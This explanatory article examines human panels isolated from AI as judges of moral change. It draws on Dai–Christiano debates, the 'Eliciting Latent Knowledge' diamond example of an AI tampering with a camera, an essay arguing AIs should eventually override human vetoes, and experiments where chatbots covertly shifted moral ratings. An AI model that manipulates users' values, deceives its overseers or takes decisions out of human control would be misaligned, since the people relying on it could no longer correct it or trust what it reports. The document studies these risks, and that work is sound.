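# Human panels isolated from AI as judges of moral questions

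## What a quarantined panel is and what problem it answers

A quarantined panel is a group of people kept away from AI systems and AI-made material while they deliberate on moral questions and reach verdicts. The idea comes from the debate over how a society can tell whether a change in its values is an improvement when AI systems helped cause the change. It draws on older institutions, chiefly juries kept in a hotel during a trial and citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery, hear evidence and make recommendations.

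Suppose forty million people in one country use the same AI adviser for everyday questions, and many of them ask it about their families, such as whether they should take their father in or have to keep visiting a mother who was unkind to them. The adviser is polite and well informed, and over five years its answers lean slightly towards the view that adult children owe their parents only what they freely choose to give. No single answer would strike anyone as propaganda. Over the same period, the share of adults who hold that view rises from 40 to 68 per cent. When a polling company then asks whether attitudes to family have changed for the better, most people say yes.

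That answer would normally be some evidence, since people who have lived with both the old attitude and the new one know a lot about each. But here the adviser has shaped both the new attitude and the standard people use to judge it. Someone who has come to believe that children owe their parents nothing will see the spread of that belief as progress.

### Why the approval counts for little

The British philosopher Bernard Williams made a version of this point about political power. According to *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022), his "critical theory principle" is that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if that same power produced the acceptance. For example, a state that teaches children to believe in its right to rule cannot cite their belief to justify its rule. Williams also applied the idea to individual moral beliefs. If a person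 discovers that she accepts a moral claim only because of someone's power, she no longer has a reason to accept it.

The adviser coerces nobody, so the principle might not apply to it. Aytac argues that the principle is really about how people form beliefs. It rules out circular reasoning, so it also disqualifies cases in which no one dominates anyone. Aytac counts this as a fault in a theory of legitimate government, which should rule out domination and nothing else. For judging moral change it seems more like a merit, because the reasoning is circular whether or not anybody used force. The word "only" limits the argument, though. A woman who nursed her father for nine years has reasons that the adviser did not give her, so her approval keeps some of its weight.

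A hypothetical example shows how an adviser's influence can make public approval less informative. Suppose that, without this influence, the public would approve of 70 per cent of real improvements and 40 per cent of changes for the worse. An observer who starts at even odds and learns that the public approves of a change should then be about 64 per cent confident that it is an improvement (0.7 divided by the sum of 0.7 and 0.4). If the adviser can win public approval for almost anything, say 90 per cent of improvements and 85 per cent of changes for the worse, that approval should raise the observer's confidence only to about 51 per cent. Approval would be informative again if the adviser promoted only real improvements, but the poll's reliability would then depend on the adviser's good judgement, which the poll was supposed to check.

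### How a well-meaning adviser could cause this

Nothing in the example requires bad intent. Developers usually train an AI system as if a person's preferences were fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models preferences that change, and finds that several common training practices then resemble objectives that reward a system for influencing the preferences it has to satisfy. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the AI safety forums, describes a cruder pressure, which arises because developers can easily find out whether an answer persuaded people by asking them, but need an expert to check whether it was correct. The essay also describes an assistant that earns a user's trust on everyday matters, where she can see that it is right. She then turns to it on matters where she can't tell. What someone owes a parent is one of those matters.

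According to the same essay, short conversations are unlikely to change people much, partly because evolution should have left humans hard to manipulate and partly because political canvassing has such small effects. The risk it describes comes from long hours spent with AI companions and tutors. Newer experiments weaken the argument about short conversations. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), for example, shifts in moral judgement were still present after 14 days.

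Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, made a broader argument around the end of 2018 in the Alignment Forum post *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. Machine-learning systems tend to work well on inputs that resemble their training data, but they can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs or ones an adversary has chosen to fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. People formed their values in a fairly narrow range of situations, and an AI that sincerely tries to help could take them outside that range. It could give them power faster than their moral development can keep up. It could offer pleasures that some part of human motivation is unable to refuse. If people ask it to help them work out what they really want, it may produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai grants that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI,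 but fears that AI speeds up technology more than it speeds up the understanding of how to handle it.

Readers of the post reasonably objected that humans can reason explicitly, notice that a case is strange and slow down, and that explicit reasoning has coped with a world very unlike the one in which it evolved. Dai replied that gut feeling and reasoning do check each other, but that both can be wrong in the same direction, and that a safeguard good enough against human persuaders may not hold against much stronger ones. The disagreement depends on how strong the persuader is, which is an empirical question.

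The other problem Dai discusses in the post is deliberate corruption, where someone uses an AI to manipulate other people's values for his own benefit. Dai briefly considers cutting off all outside contact, even with people, since they might pass on what an AI told them, but he rejects this as very bad for a person's own moral development. A quarantined panel is a milder form of this isolation because its members have each other and go home afterward, but the same objection applies more strongly the longer the isolation lasts.

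Not all AI influence is damaging. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* separates legitimate from illegitimate changes of value and asks that AI systems neither cause the illegitimate ones nor hold back the legitimate ones. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with chatbots, using coding rules that try to draw this line. The rules count a user as having learned something if she thinks over the chatbot's view and adopts it as authentically her own, or if her values shift because the chatbot corrected a factual error. An outsider can apply the rule about factual errors. The rule about authenticity is less reliable, because a skilled persuader would leave people feeling that the new view was their own.

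### What the quarantine keeps out

AI influence reaches people by two routes. Direct exposure is using an AI system or reading text that one knows came from an AI. Ambient exposure is AI influence that arrives through other people, media, schooling or language. A bus driver who has never used an AI adviser may still hear its view of family duty from his sister, read it in a newspaper column drafted with its help, and pick it up from a phrase that everyone at work has started using ("you don't owe them that").

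Organisers can stop direct exposure on the day the panel meets by taking away phones and checking documents. They can also stop new ambient exposure if they control who comes in, but they cannot undo the five years of it that members have already had. A washout period, which is time away from an influence so that its effect can fade, might help with a half-remembered argument but seems less likely to help with a norm that the driver absorbed from people he loves.

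### Three jobs for a panel

How good a panel has to be depends on what it is for. Its most ambitious use is as the moral evaluator, the body whose verdict settles whether a change in values or conduct is an improvement. A government or an AI developer binds itself to follow that verdict, so any mistake the panel makes goes directly into practice.

A panel could instead audit decisions that a ministry or a company makes with whatever AI help it likes, examining a sample and objecting to some. If an objection is unfounded, the decision just gets a second look, and if the panel misses an error, the outcome is roughly what it would have been without the panel, unless the decision-makers grow careless because they know that someone is checking.

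The panel could instead have no authority and serve as a comparison group. Researchers would put the same question to the panel and to people who still use the adviser, and treat the difference between their answers as an estimate of the adviser's effect. This comes close to Williams's test, which Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes as the counterfactual question of whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. Nobody can rerun a country's last five years without the adviser, but a comparison group is a small and partial substitute.

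Measuring an adviser's effect requires less wisdom from the panel than its other jobs do, but many more members. If twelve members split evenly, the true share of the population on either side could be anywhere from about a fifth to about four fifths. With 400 members, the margin shrinks to about five points either way. Two limits remain at any size. Both groups have had some ambient exposure to AI, so the gap between them will tend to understate the adviser's total effect. The gap also shows only that the adviser made a difference, not which group judges better.

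### Questions of fact and questions of value

Juries are the obvious model for such a panel, but jurors in a criminal trial mostly answer questions of fact. Was the defendant in the house that night? There is an answer whether or not the jury finds it, and now and then a DNA test or a confession shows that the jury got it wrong. So researchers can at least ask how often juries err, and whether sequestration, which keeps jurors apart from the public, the press and their families, makes them err less. (Jurors also decide things like whether a driver took reasonable care, and there the checking is already harder.)

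Whether a country is better off when grown children feel less bound to their parents is only partly a factual question. A panel can simply be wrong about how many old people live alone, or what years of caring do to a carer's health. But two panels with all the same facts may still disagree about whether the country is better off, and no later discovery will show which of them erred. A commenter on *Risks from AI persuasion* made this point about philosophy in general, saying that it is as easy as in any other field to ask people whether an argument persuaded them, but there is very little idea of what would make the argument correct. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* reaches a similar conclusion through formal analysis, suggesting that when preferences change, there may be no definitive standard of what is best. In the example, the public of five years ago and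 the public of today each judge the change by their own standards.

One of Dai's readers asked how a person's values could be corrupt at all if those values are themselves the standard. Dai had no formal answer, only the intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others. An extreme case would be a value that a cosmic ray put into someone's brain. In a similar discussion, Bridgers replied to a critic that people can be inaccurate about their own values when they are short of time or know too little, while human judgement can still be what makes something a human value. On that view, it makes sense to improve the conditions in which people judge, and a quarantine is one attempt to do so.

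No one can check a panel's moral verdicts against the right answers, so no one can use the panel's accuracy to decide how long the isolation should last or which witnesses to choose. If members drift back to the old view of family duty after a month away from AI, they may have recovered their own judgement or forgotten a good argument. Agreement between several panels would show that the procedure gives stable results, but the panels could all share the same bias, so most of the trust in their verdicts has to come from the procedure itself.

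### Four requirements, and how they conflict

A procedure that deserved this trust would have to meet at least four requirements:

- Insulation. AI influence does not reach the members while they deliberate and, as far as anyone can manage it, has not shaped their view of the question beforehand.
- Competence. The members understand the facts and the competing arguments well enough to judge.
- Representativeness. Their relevant views are close to those of the population they stand for.
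- Acceptance. People outside the panel, including those who dislike the verdict, see a reason to take it seriously.

Meeting one of these requirements often makes another harder to meet. Suppose a panel has to judge whether it is good for widows to talk every evening to a simulation of a dead husband. The widows who do this know the most about it, but they can't serve on a panel insulated from AI. The same problem affects the briefing, which is the questions, documents and witnesses that organisers put before the members. If most experts now write with AI, a strict organiser will have little recent material to hand out.

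If nine adults in ten use the adviser, a panel of people who have never used it must come from the remaining tenth, who probably differ from everyone else in other ways too. Training the members with six months of seminars on moral philosophy would make them more competent but less like their neighbours. Isolation protects the members, but it could also make their verdict harder for the public to accept, because outsiders can't see how they reached it. In the example, 68 per cent of the country now holds the adviser's view, and many of them would regard a verdict against it as the opinion of people who had missed the last five years.

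Designers of public deliberation already face a similar problem in the political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma", in which broad participation, serious deliberation and political equality trade off against one another. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI could ease that trilemma. Designers of a quarantined panel give up any such help and have a fourth requirement to meet, which is insulating the panel from AI.

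### Whether anyone has built one

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have set up a panel for this purpose. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes the closest experiment, which ran in Finland in spring 2026 with about 400 university students. The students deliberated about the use of AI in higher education, and the researchers independently varied whether AI was used to learn about the topic and whether it was used to bring different viewpoints together. A design like that normally includes groups that use AI for neither, which would make them similar to a quarantined panel. But the experiment was designed to test how the tools affect knowledge, attitudes, trust and the quality of discussion, not to have students judge whether a moral change was an improvement. Keeping AI out of one exercise also doesn't keep it out of the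 participants' lives.

Practitioners are mostly interested in bringing AI into panels rather than keeping it out. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) reports that organisers of citizens' assemblies increasingly want to do this. The evidence on isolated judges therefore has to come from institutions built for other reasons, and the fullest picture of what strict isolation would involve comes from a thought experiment about people in a secure box.

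## The thought experiment of people in a secure box

The secure box comes from an online discussion in early 2017. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, had written about a long disagreement between Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people want, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Wei Dai commented that he was more pessimistic than either side. He wrote that humans may need a lot of help and a gentle environment before they can work out what they really value, and that nobody knows how to provide these. Where people can't check their ideas by experiment or proof, their opinions tend to diverge, as in politics and religion.

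Taylor answered with a plan an AI could follow. The AI puts some people in a secure box with food and housing, gathers as much power as it can while keeping the box intact, and after 100 years asks the people what to do next. They can settle some questions then and leave the rest for another century.

Taylor knew that the plan had ugly features, such as only the people in the box surviving. She wanted to know which features bothered Dai most, and whether building such an AI would require solving the philosophical problems he worried about. The AI in her plan has to understand what it means to keep the box safe, but it doesn't need a theory of ethics. The people inside are a moral evaluator in the most ambitious sense, since the AI will do whatever they decide.

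### How capable the people have to be

Dai thought the plan might produce a reasonable answer if the box held something like the 10,000 smartest, sanest and most philosophically able people on Earth. Even then, the result would depend on how well they passed those qualities on to their children and pupils, because the original 10,000 would be dead by the time the AI asked. Christiano thought this bar was far too high. He would have accepted one person with one day to think, and he thought ten people with ten days would be better. The only minimum he saw was that people should be able to make some progress.

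Dai replied that the people would eventually have to solve all the important philosophical problems, including hard ones that come up later, when nobody outside is alive to help. They would also have to leave an enormous amount of power unused until they knew how to use it safely. Christiano explained that by progress he meant becoming smarter without losing one's values. He argued that people who learn to run a better discussion, or find a safe way to improve their own minds, are then better able to make the next improvement. They would get stuck only if they could find no further improvement, and he thought this was about as likely inside the box as anywhere else. Dai hadn't imagined that the box would contain the technology for improving minds.

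Another participant objected to ranking thinkers by ability at all, arguing that philosophical problems are not yet well formulated. On this view, people who think for ten years would arrive at different values from people who think for a day, rather than at better answers to the same question.

Christiano's low bar is plausible for people who can keep improving for as long as they like. It is less plausible for a quarantined panel that meets for four weekends to decide what grown children owe their parents. Its members have little time to get better at deliberating, so they must be nearly good enough when they arrive. If the objection about ranking thinkers is right, the verdict will also depend partly on the number of weekends, which organisers have no neutral way to choose.

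### Whether the box can keep messages out

People who will one day direct an immensely powerful AI are worth attacking, and Dai pointed out that a rival AI could do this by getting a manipulative message to them. Attack is generally easier than defence, and an attacker has to succeed only once. If the chance of a successful attack were 1 per cent a year, the box would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting the century. To raise that to 95 per cent, the defender would have to keep the yearly risk to about 0.05 per cent, against technologies that nobody could foresee when the century began.

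Christiano replied that guarding the box seemed no harder than guarding the AI's own hardware. If the walls hold, the AI can choose not to pass any messages in. Dai disagreed, because an AI can protect itself in ways that people can't. It can run several copies of itself and check them against each other, spread itself over many places and kinds of hardware, and redesign its own software. He also worried that an attacker might find a way to send a message that the AI's definition of "secure" didn't count as a breach. Christiano answered that the extra risk would last only until people could be run as software, because that software could have the same protections. He also thought the AI would need a working understanding of what it means for the people in the box to be in control, but not a formal definition.

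A panel that sits for a month is exposed to attack for much less time. At the same risk of 1 per cent a year, an attacker would have less than one chance in a thousand of succeeding. But Christiano's reply depends on passing no messages, and a panel has to hear about the change it is judging. Even the people in Taylor's box would need a message at the end. After 100 years, they would have to learn what had happened outside before they could say what to do next, and only the AI would be there to tell them. A dishonest or mistaken briefing could then mislead them even if their isolation had worked perfectly.

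### Another hundred years

Dai asked what fraction of the people would vote to go back in for another hundred years if, after a century, they still hadn't worked out how to use the power safely. Christiano expected many to be happy to stay if life in the box kept improving. The box could grow into something like a small city and then a small country, developing however its inhabitants thought would best help them work things out. They would miss some pleasures available outside, but he thought most of the obvious improvements to life would not interfere with their thinking.

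A box the size of a small country would be more bearable, but it would also have schools, careers and factions, and its people would try to manipulate one another as people do elsewhere. The wall would keep out rival AIs but wouldn't protect voters from a talented demagogue inside. By year 100, the voters would be descendants of the people who went in. Having known nothing else might make them more willing to stay, but it wouldn't make them better judges. Studies of real confinement can't settle how such a society would turn out, because they follow people for months rather than generations.

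### Everyone outside

Dai also objected on practical grounds to leaving most of humanity out. People who know that a project excludes them will put their resources into other AI projects. The AI that guards the box would then start with a small share of the world's power, and most of the future's potential value would already be lost. A quarantined panel excludes people much more mildly, but it also depends on their cooperation, since a government can't easily act on a verdict that most of the country refuses to recognise.

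The other drawback of the box is delay. Dai expected that an AI that has to wait for slow human thinkers would fall behind AIs that don't. Christiano thought that destructive technologies would force society to learn to coordinate anyway, and that the same arrangements could stop people from acting on half-finished philosophy. He was prepared to argue that if society had not managed this before advanced AI arrived, it would still have at least an even chance of managing it before a catastrophe.

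Dai found that estimate very high. He said that AIs with no concern for human values would mostly want to avoid a destructive technology too, but would have no reason to join a pact to wait, because they could take advantage of human confusion about philosophy. Another participant replied that those AIs might also want time if they had complicated values of their own to work out. The argument about the box ended without agreement. Dai said he didn't think anyone had meant the box to be realistic. Christiano had hoped it would be easier to agree about than his actual proposals, and was happy to drop it.

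### Shielding deliberation from competition

Christiano came back to the subject in 2021, when he argued for decoupling deliberation from competition. He used "deliberation" to mean people thinking about what they want, learning about the world, talking to each other and settling their disagreements. "Competition" covered making money, running political campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. Competition pushes people to become whoever can win, to rely on whichever AI is available first, and to adopt whatever beliefs spread best. Christiano expected AI to speed up competition and feared that this would lead humanity to a future it didn't want.

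People could try to pause competition while they think, but they would have to halt economic development as well as war, since either could give someone an advantage later. Decoupling means letting competition continue while trying to keep it from affecting what people conclude. In Christiano's example, two rivals, Alice and Bob, each have an AI that makes money, fights on their behalf and keeps them safe. They take as long as they need to decide what they want, then tell their AIs how to use the influence the AIs have gathered. This is like Taylor's box, except that everyone gets one. It works only if the AIs serve their owners. If they don't, the best way to compete may be to empower systems that have goals of their own, and in that case people would lose control over how their society's values change.

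Persuasion is hard to place in this scheme because it belongs to both sides. If Alice and Bob talk while they deliberate, each can learn what the other knows, and contact with other people helps them stay sane. Someone who takes a view seriously may also find better arguments for it than an outsider would. But each also has a motive to filter what they say, mislead the other and play on the other's fears. That gives both a reason to become smarter quickly, perhaps by relying on an AI they shouldn't trust, even if they would rather go slowly.

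They could avoid this by separating and thinking alone, perhaps for a very long time, but they might then be unable to come back together. Either might become hostile while they were apart, which would make it very hard to negotiate in good faith. Christiano suggested that they could share details of what had happened to them since they separated, or each could join a new community, built for the purpose, whose origins the other trusts. He called such approaches exotic and did not claim to have a clean answer.

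A panel faces a version of this problem when it reports. Its members have to persuade people who have been talking to the adviser all along, and who can't tell whether the panel's confidence comes from careful discussion or from one forceful member.

Christiano also considered keeping out news of who is winning. Alice and Bob would find it easier to promise each other fair treatment while neither knows who will end up with the power, so they might agree not to look at the results until they have a deal. Panel organisers could easily try something similar by not telling members which party or company would gain from each verdict, although members might guess.

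### Competition as a check on bad reasoning

Protecting people from competition also protects them from some of the consequences of thinking badly. Christiano imagined a community that reasons so poorly that it keeps getting facts wrong and reaches insane conclusions about what to do with its resources. Normally it would lose out to people with more accurate views, but if its share of the future is guaranteed, it can go on as before. He still favoured decoupling deliberation from competition, and hoped to keep some harmless forms of competition, such as countries trying to be good places to live. He thought a careful person would also look for choices that would have made her lose in open competition and ask whether she still stood by them.

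Dai suspected that the problem was much bigger, and that perhaps hardly anyone knows how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. He argued that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and to keep up in living standards. Without that pressure, standards could drift as fashions do. People's beliefs, like their clothes, are partly signals to others, and it is unclear what would correct a fashionable way of reasoning that led away from the truth.

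Dai thought that failures of deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10 per cent would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10 per cent to failures that are harder to avoid, and he saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently. Dai granted that direct evidence is hard to get, but pointed to what he saw as a severe recent decline in reasoning on both sides of American politics. His example is weak evidence about isolation, because the people he described were living in an open society with plenty of competition.

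Drift is probably a minor worry for a panel that sits for a month, since the members bring their standards from home and soon go back. It would matter much more for a permanent panel that recruits and trains its own successors, because each generation would learn what counts as a good argument from the one before.

### A chain of delegates

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sketches a way to rely on human judgement without a fixed group of judges. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each plan it might follow. Some plans produce a reassuring picture because they tamper with the camera. The AI must in some sense know about the tampering, since it predicted the picture correctly. The researchers want to train it to report what it knows.

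"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concentrates on questions that people already understand and that have clear answers, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. An AI that answered only those questions honestly could not say which distant future would be best. The chain of delegates is meant to fill that gap.

The procedure starts with a judgement that an ordinary person can make. Suppose she asks the AI what would happen to her over the next 24 hours under each plan it is considering. She might miss a meal under one plan but not under another. She then picks a delegate, H1, who is the future version of herself she would most like to put in charge, or somebody else if she expects to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely. H1 picks H2, H2 picks H3, and so on for a long time. The AI has to predict these choices because the delegates are still in the future. It then takes the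 action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

The future is uncertain, so in a more realistic version each step selects a probability distribution over possible delegates. The new distribution is the one with the highest expected value as judged by a random member of the previous distribution. Christiano and colleagues admit that this raises difficult questions about how to combine people's judgements, but they believe they can resolve them. They don't expect the AI to foresee in any detail what distant delegates will think. It only has to keep people safe, gather influence that those people can use in many ways, and wait for them to work out what they want.

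Small errors could build up along the chain. If each daily choice had a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving what the first person cared about, and nobody corrected any mistakes, the chance of preserving it for ten years would be under 3 per cent. A later delegate might notice an error and undo it, but she might also have inherited the outlook that caused it. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk as essentially unavoidable. People already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, so anyone who hopes to become wiser relies on the same sort of chain.

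The organisers of a fixed panel choose its members once, by a public rule, and the panel's mistakes are limited to its verdicts. In the chain, each delegate inherits the authority to choose the next, so an early mistake can affect every later choice. The chain can also improve in a way that a panel with a deadline can't, because its delegates can grow wiser before anyone has to answer the hard questions. But it begins with one person's trust in her own future self. A stranger who disagrees with her has no particular reason to accept the answers her chain reaches, though he might accept those of a panel chosen by lot.

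The plan does borrow one idea close to a quarantine, which is that the people who evaluate a possible future should not be the ones who live in it. It might be easier for an AI to make future people feel satisfied than to serve them well, but with separate judges, manipulating the inhabitants would not improve the AI's score. The judges still learn about that future by questioning the AI, though, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have different preferences from anyone who lives there.

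### Telling manipulation from deliberation

Choosing a good delegate is difficult when someone has influenced her in a way nobody can see. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer whose only aim is to fill the world with paperclips. Five years after seeing it, a man decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his life to making them. He has eaten well, nobody has threatened him, and he can look back over his thinking without finding anything wrong. He could ask ordinary questions and get honest answers without discovering the problem, because he doesn't understand how the advertisement worked and wouldn't know what to ask.

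Their tentative solution is to compare him with the other people he might have become. Before he saw the advertisement, he had no strong preference between it and hundreds of others. If nearly all the versions of him who saw a different advertisement think that a world of paperclips would be bad, then the one who disagrees is suspect. This works without anyone identifying the manipulation, but it requires successful manipulation to be rare, so that its result is unusual among histories that looked equally good in advance.

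The researchers also describe a case where simple averaging fails. Suppose that people stay sane only in roughly normal air, and slowly lose their minds in most other mixtures. An AI that compared many possible atmospheres would find that most versions of a person go mad, and might conclude that good reasoning leads to madness. The researchers therefore add a preference for conditions close to the ones humans are adapted to. They don't prefer whatever would have happened by default, because the default may include somebody else's manipulation. They describe all this as their best current guess, and are unsure whether an AI could answer so many questions about what might have happened instead.

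Organisers could make a similar comparison with real people by running ten panels on the same question, each with different witnesses and documents. If nine panels reject a change and one welcomes it, the organisers should look closely at what the tenth panel heard. They shouldn't automatically throw out its verdict, because it may have been the only panel to hear a good argument. In a society that kept slaves, most panels might have defended slavery, and the one that condemned it would have looked mistaken.

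The method is least useful against an influence that has reached everybody, such as five years with the same adviser, because all ten panels would share it. Comparing them with panels from a country that never had the adviser would help somewhat, but the two countries would also differ in other ways.

### Handing moral reflection to AI

In the schemes described so far, people make the final decisions, at least until they choose to give up that power. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions themselves. The author, who blogs under that name, wrote the essay while visiting Forethought, a research organisation. The proposed AIs would think carefully about moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, rather than hold today's values fixed.

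The first argument for handing over to AIs is that they could do better than people. Human evolution was not guided by morality, while developers can try to build AIs that are as honest and compassionate as they like. AIs could also become far more intelligent than people, and fast enough to deal with crises too urgent for human deliberation.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the consequences of moral error could be enormous. On one plausible theory, the best population is the one with the greatest total welfare. On another, an extra happy life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain threshold. The ideal world on the threshold theory might have only about 1 per cent of the value possible on the total theory, and the ideal world on the total theory might be positively bad on the threshold theory. Philosophers who have spent their careers on such questions still disagree, so the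 public seems unlikely to get them right.

A natural compromise would be to let AIs advise and people decide. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this for a transitional period but doubts that it would be enough in the long run, because people often ignore moral conclusions they find strange or inconvenient. For example, people who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely change their diet, and they would probably ignore an AI that urged them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously. Bentham's Bulldog argues that once AIs judge better than people do, a human veto would be like letting a novice overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

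The essay also responds to the fear that AI would lead human values somewhere alien. Over long periods, values will either stay fixed or change. Fixing them would be terrible, as it would have been if the ancient Egyptians had fixed theirs. If values are going to change, it is better for careful reflection to guide them than for the values that spread most easily to become dominant.

These points count against treating a quarantined panel as a final authority. Keeping AI away from its members doesn't correct the errors they brought with them. A panel of ancient Egyptians, perfectly isolated from outside influence, would probably have approved of most of what ancient Egypt did. If people today are neglecting something just as serious, isolation might keep the panel from hearing the argument that would have made them notice it.

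Bentham's Bulldog doesn't want to hand over power to AIs until there is strong evidence that they have no hidden aims, have stable preferences but remain open to changing their values for good reasons, and have done well in lower-stakes work such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog also wants evidence that they are good at philosophy, and suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether AIs are better at it than the best humans.

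The worry about corrupted judges applies most directly to the survey. By the time anyone runs it, the philosophers may have spent years discussing their ideas with AIs, and some may have learned from those AIs what a good argument looks like. Their approval would then come partly from the systems they were assessing. The chess comparison fails here too, because anyone can check that Carlsen wins his games, but there is no agreed way to score moral philosophy. A benchmark would need answers that somebody trusts. The essay concedes that ethics seems harder to verify than many other fields, and leaves its fuller reply to a later piece.

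Its other safeguards have related weaknesses. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking the AI itself whether there are objective moral truths, once people are confident in its philosophical ability, but that confidence would come largely from the same tests. Requiring AIs from several companies to agree before they take power would make it harder for one company to impose its own aims, but would protect less against errors the AIs share because they learned from similar text and human ratings. Public consent would not settle the matter either, because if people agree to hand over power after years of advice from AIs, Williams's question applies to that agreement as well as to their acceptance of a state.

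A quarantine would only partly help, because philosophers have to read an AI's moral arguments to assess them, and reading them exposes the philosophers directly to the AI's influence. Organisers could ask philosophers who have spent time away from AI to record their own answers to a set of moral problems, then show them the AI's arguments and ask again. Those particular arguments couldn't have influenced the first answers, but if many philosophers changed their minds, the organisers would still have to decide whether the AI had taught them something or manipulated them.

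The essay's appeal to speed is also weaker for the largest decisions than for emergencies. Most of the value that Bentham's Bulldog hopes for lies in distant parts of space, which, according to the essay, would take a very long time to reach. That could leave room for the slower course that Christiano and colleagues prefer, in which AIs keep people safe and hold resources in reserve while people decide how to use them. People would still have to prevent anyone from claiming those resources in the meantime.

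## Experiments in which chatbots changed moral judgements

Dai and Christiano were arguing about persuaders that did not exist yet. Researchers have since measured how much real chatbots can change people's views in conversations of about five to fifteen minutes. Their results give a rough idea of what a quarantine would keep out and what panel members might lose by giving up AI.

### Five minutes with a directive chatbot

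*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* is the closest of these experiments to the example of the family adviser. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong showed 53 people, with an average age of 23, eight short scenes of bad behaviour. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In another, a father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him. Participants rated how immoral each scene was from 1 to 9, then talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud while it replied in text.

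For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed the scene with the participant and tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a randomly chosen direction if it was exactly 5. Its instructions described it as a neutral ethics coach and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. It was meant to persuade through questions and comparisons, for instance about the pressure someone had been under or the harm he could have foreseen. For the other four scenes, a control chatbot made small talk, such as asking whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each scene again straight afterwards, and 47 of them rated the scenes again about two weeks later.

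Among the 26 people who heard arguments in both directions, the average rating fell from 7.49 to 7.10 where the chatbot had argued for leniency, and rose from 3.19 to 4.44 where it had argued for strictness. Two weeks later the averages were 6.97 and 4.67. Ratings of the control scenes hardly changed.

The researchers report these shifts as effect sizes, written d. An effect size here is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The immediate shifts have a d of 0.735 for leniency and 1.576 for strictness, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, the leniency shift moves the average person past about 77 per cent of the original scores, and the strictness shift past about 94 per cent.

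The change was smaller than these numbers suggest. The leniency ratings fell by 0.39 of a point on a nine-point scale. Dividing that by the spread of the first ratings gives a d of about 0.5, and the same calculation for strictness gives about 1.4, so the researchers must have used a narrower measure of spread. When they compared the two chatbots directly, by proportional change in the ratings, d was only 0.18 straight after the conversation and 0.41 two weeks later.

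A sample this small can show that there was an effect, but not how large it was. If 26 people change by half a standard deviation on average, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9 standard deviations. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to exaggerate it, because a modest result would not have reached significance. The study also used scenes that an earlier group had rated near the middle of the scale, where ratings have room to move, so its result is not evidence that five minutes with a chatbot would change a person's mind about torture.

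The two-week result is harder to interpret because the first rating decided which way the chatbot pushed, and people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the next time, even without persuasion. To check for this, the researchers looked separately at control scenes that had started above 5. Those ratings did not change during the session, so the immediate shift looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, the control ratings fell without any persuasion, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two sets of scenes narrowed, so the chatbot's own effect may have been fading while the ratings stayed low.

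Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing, so the researchers infer that people did not notice the manipulation. That evidence is indirect, since someone can notice that a chatbot is manipulating them and still like it.

Straight after the conversation, participants' ratings of how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved had moved slightly in the chatbot's direction (d of 0.31), although the abstract reports no effect on punishment. Two weeks later the overall shift had gone, but people who had heard arguments for strictness wanted more punishment than they had at the start. A panel that recommends penalties might be a little harder to sway than one that rates wrongness. But the chatbot's instructions covered only the immorality rating, and a chatbot that argued about penalties might have changed the punishment ratings more.

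### What reasons add

A chatbot can influence people by giving them reasons, or just by giving an answer that they trust. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tried to separate these two effects with 165 people in Russia. They adapted a design by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which a participant hears several other people agree on a wrong answer before giving their own. They used 18 trolley-type moral dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. On 12 of them, participants first heard an answer that went against common moral opinion.

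About 40 people heard that answer from actors on a video call, who posed as fellow participants and all agreed. Another 40 or so heard it from what they believed was an AI, with no explanation. A similar number heard the AI give the answer with a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. The remaining participants answered with no outside influence, so the researchers knew what people would normally say.

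The researchers scored each person by the distance between her answers and a set of reference answers, and counted a smaller distance as more conformity. The average distance was 1.12 for people who heard the human majority, 1.23 for those who heard the AI with reasons and 1.56 for those who heard the AI without them. Adding reasons therefore made a large difference (d of 0.80) and brought the AI close to the human majority. (The description of this score is confusing, because the reference answers supposedly came from the control group, whose views the script was meant to oppose. The ranking here follows the researchers' own reading.)

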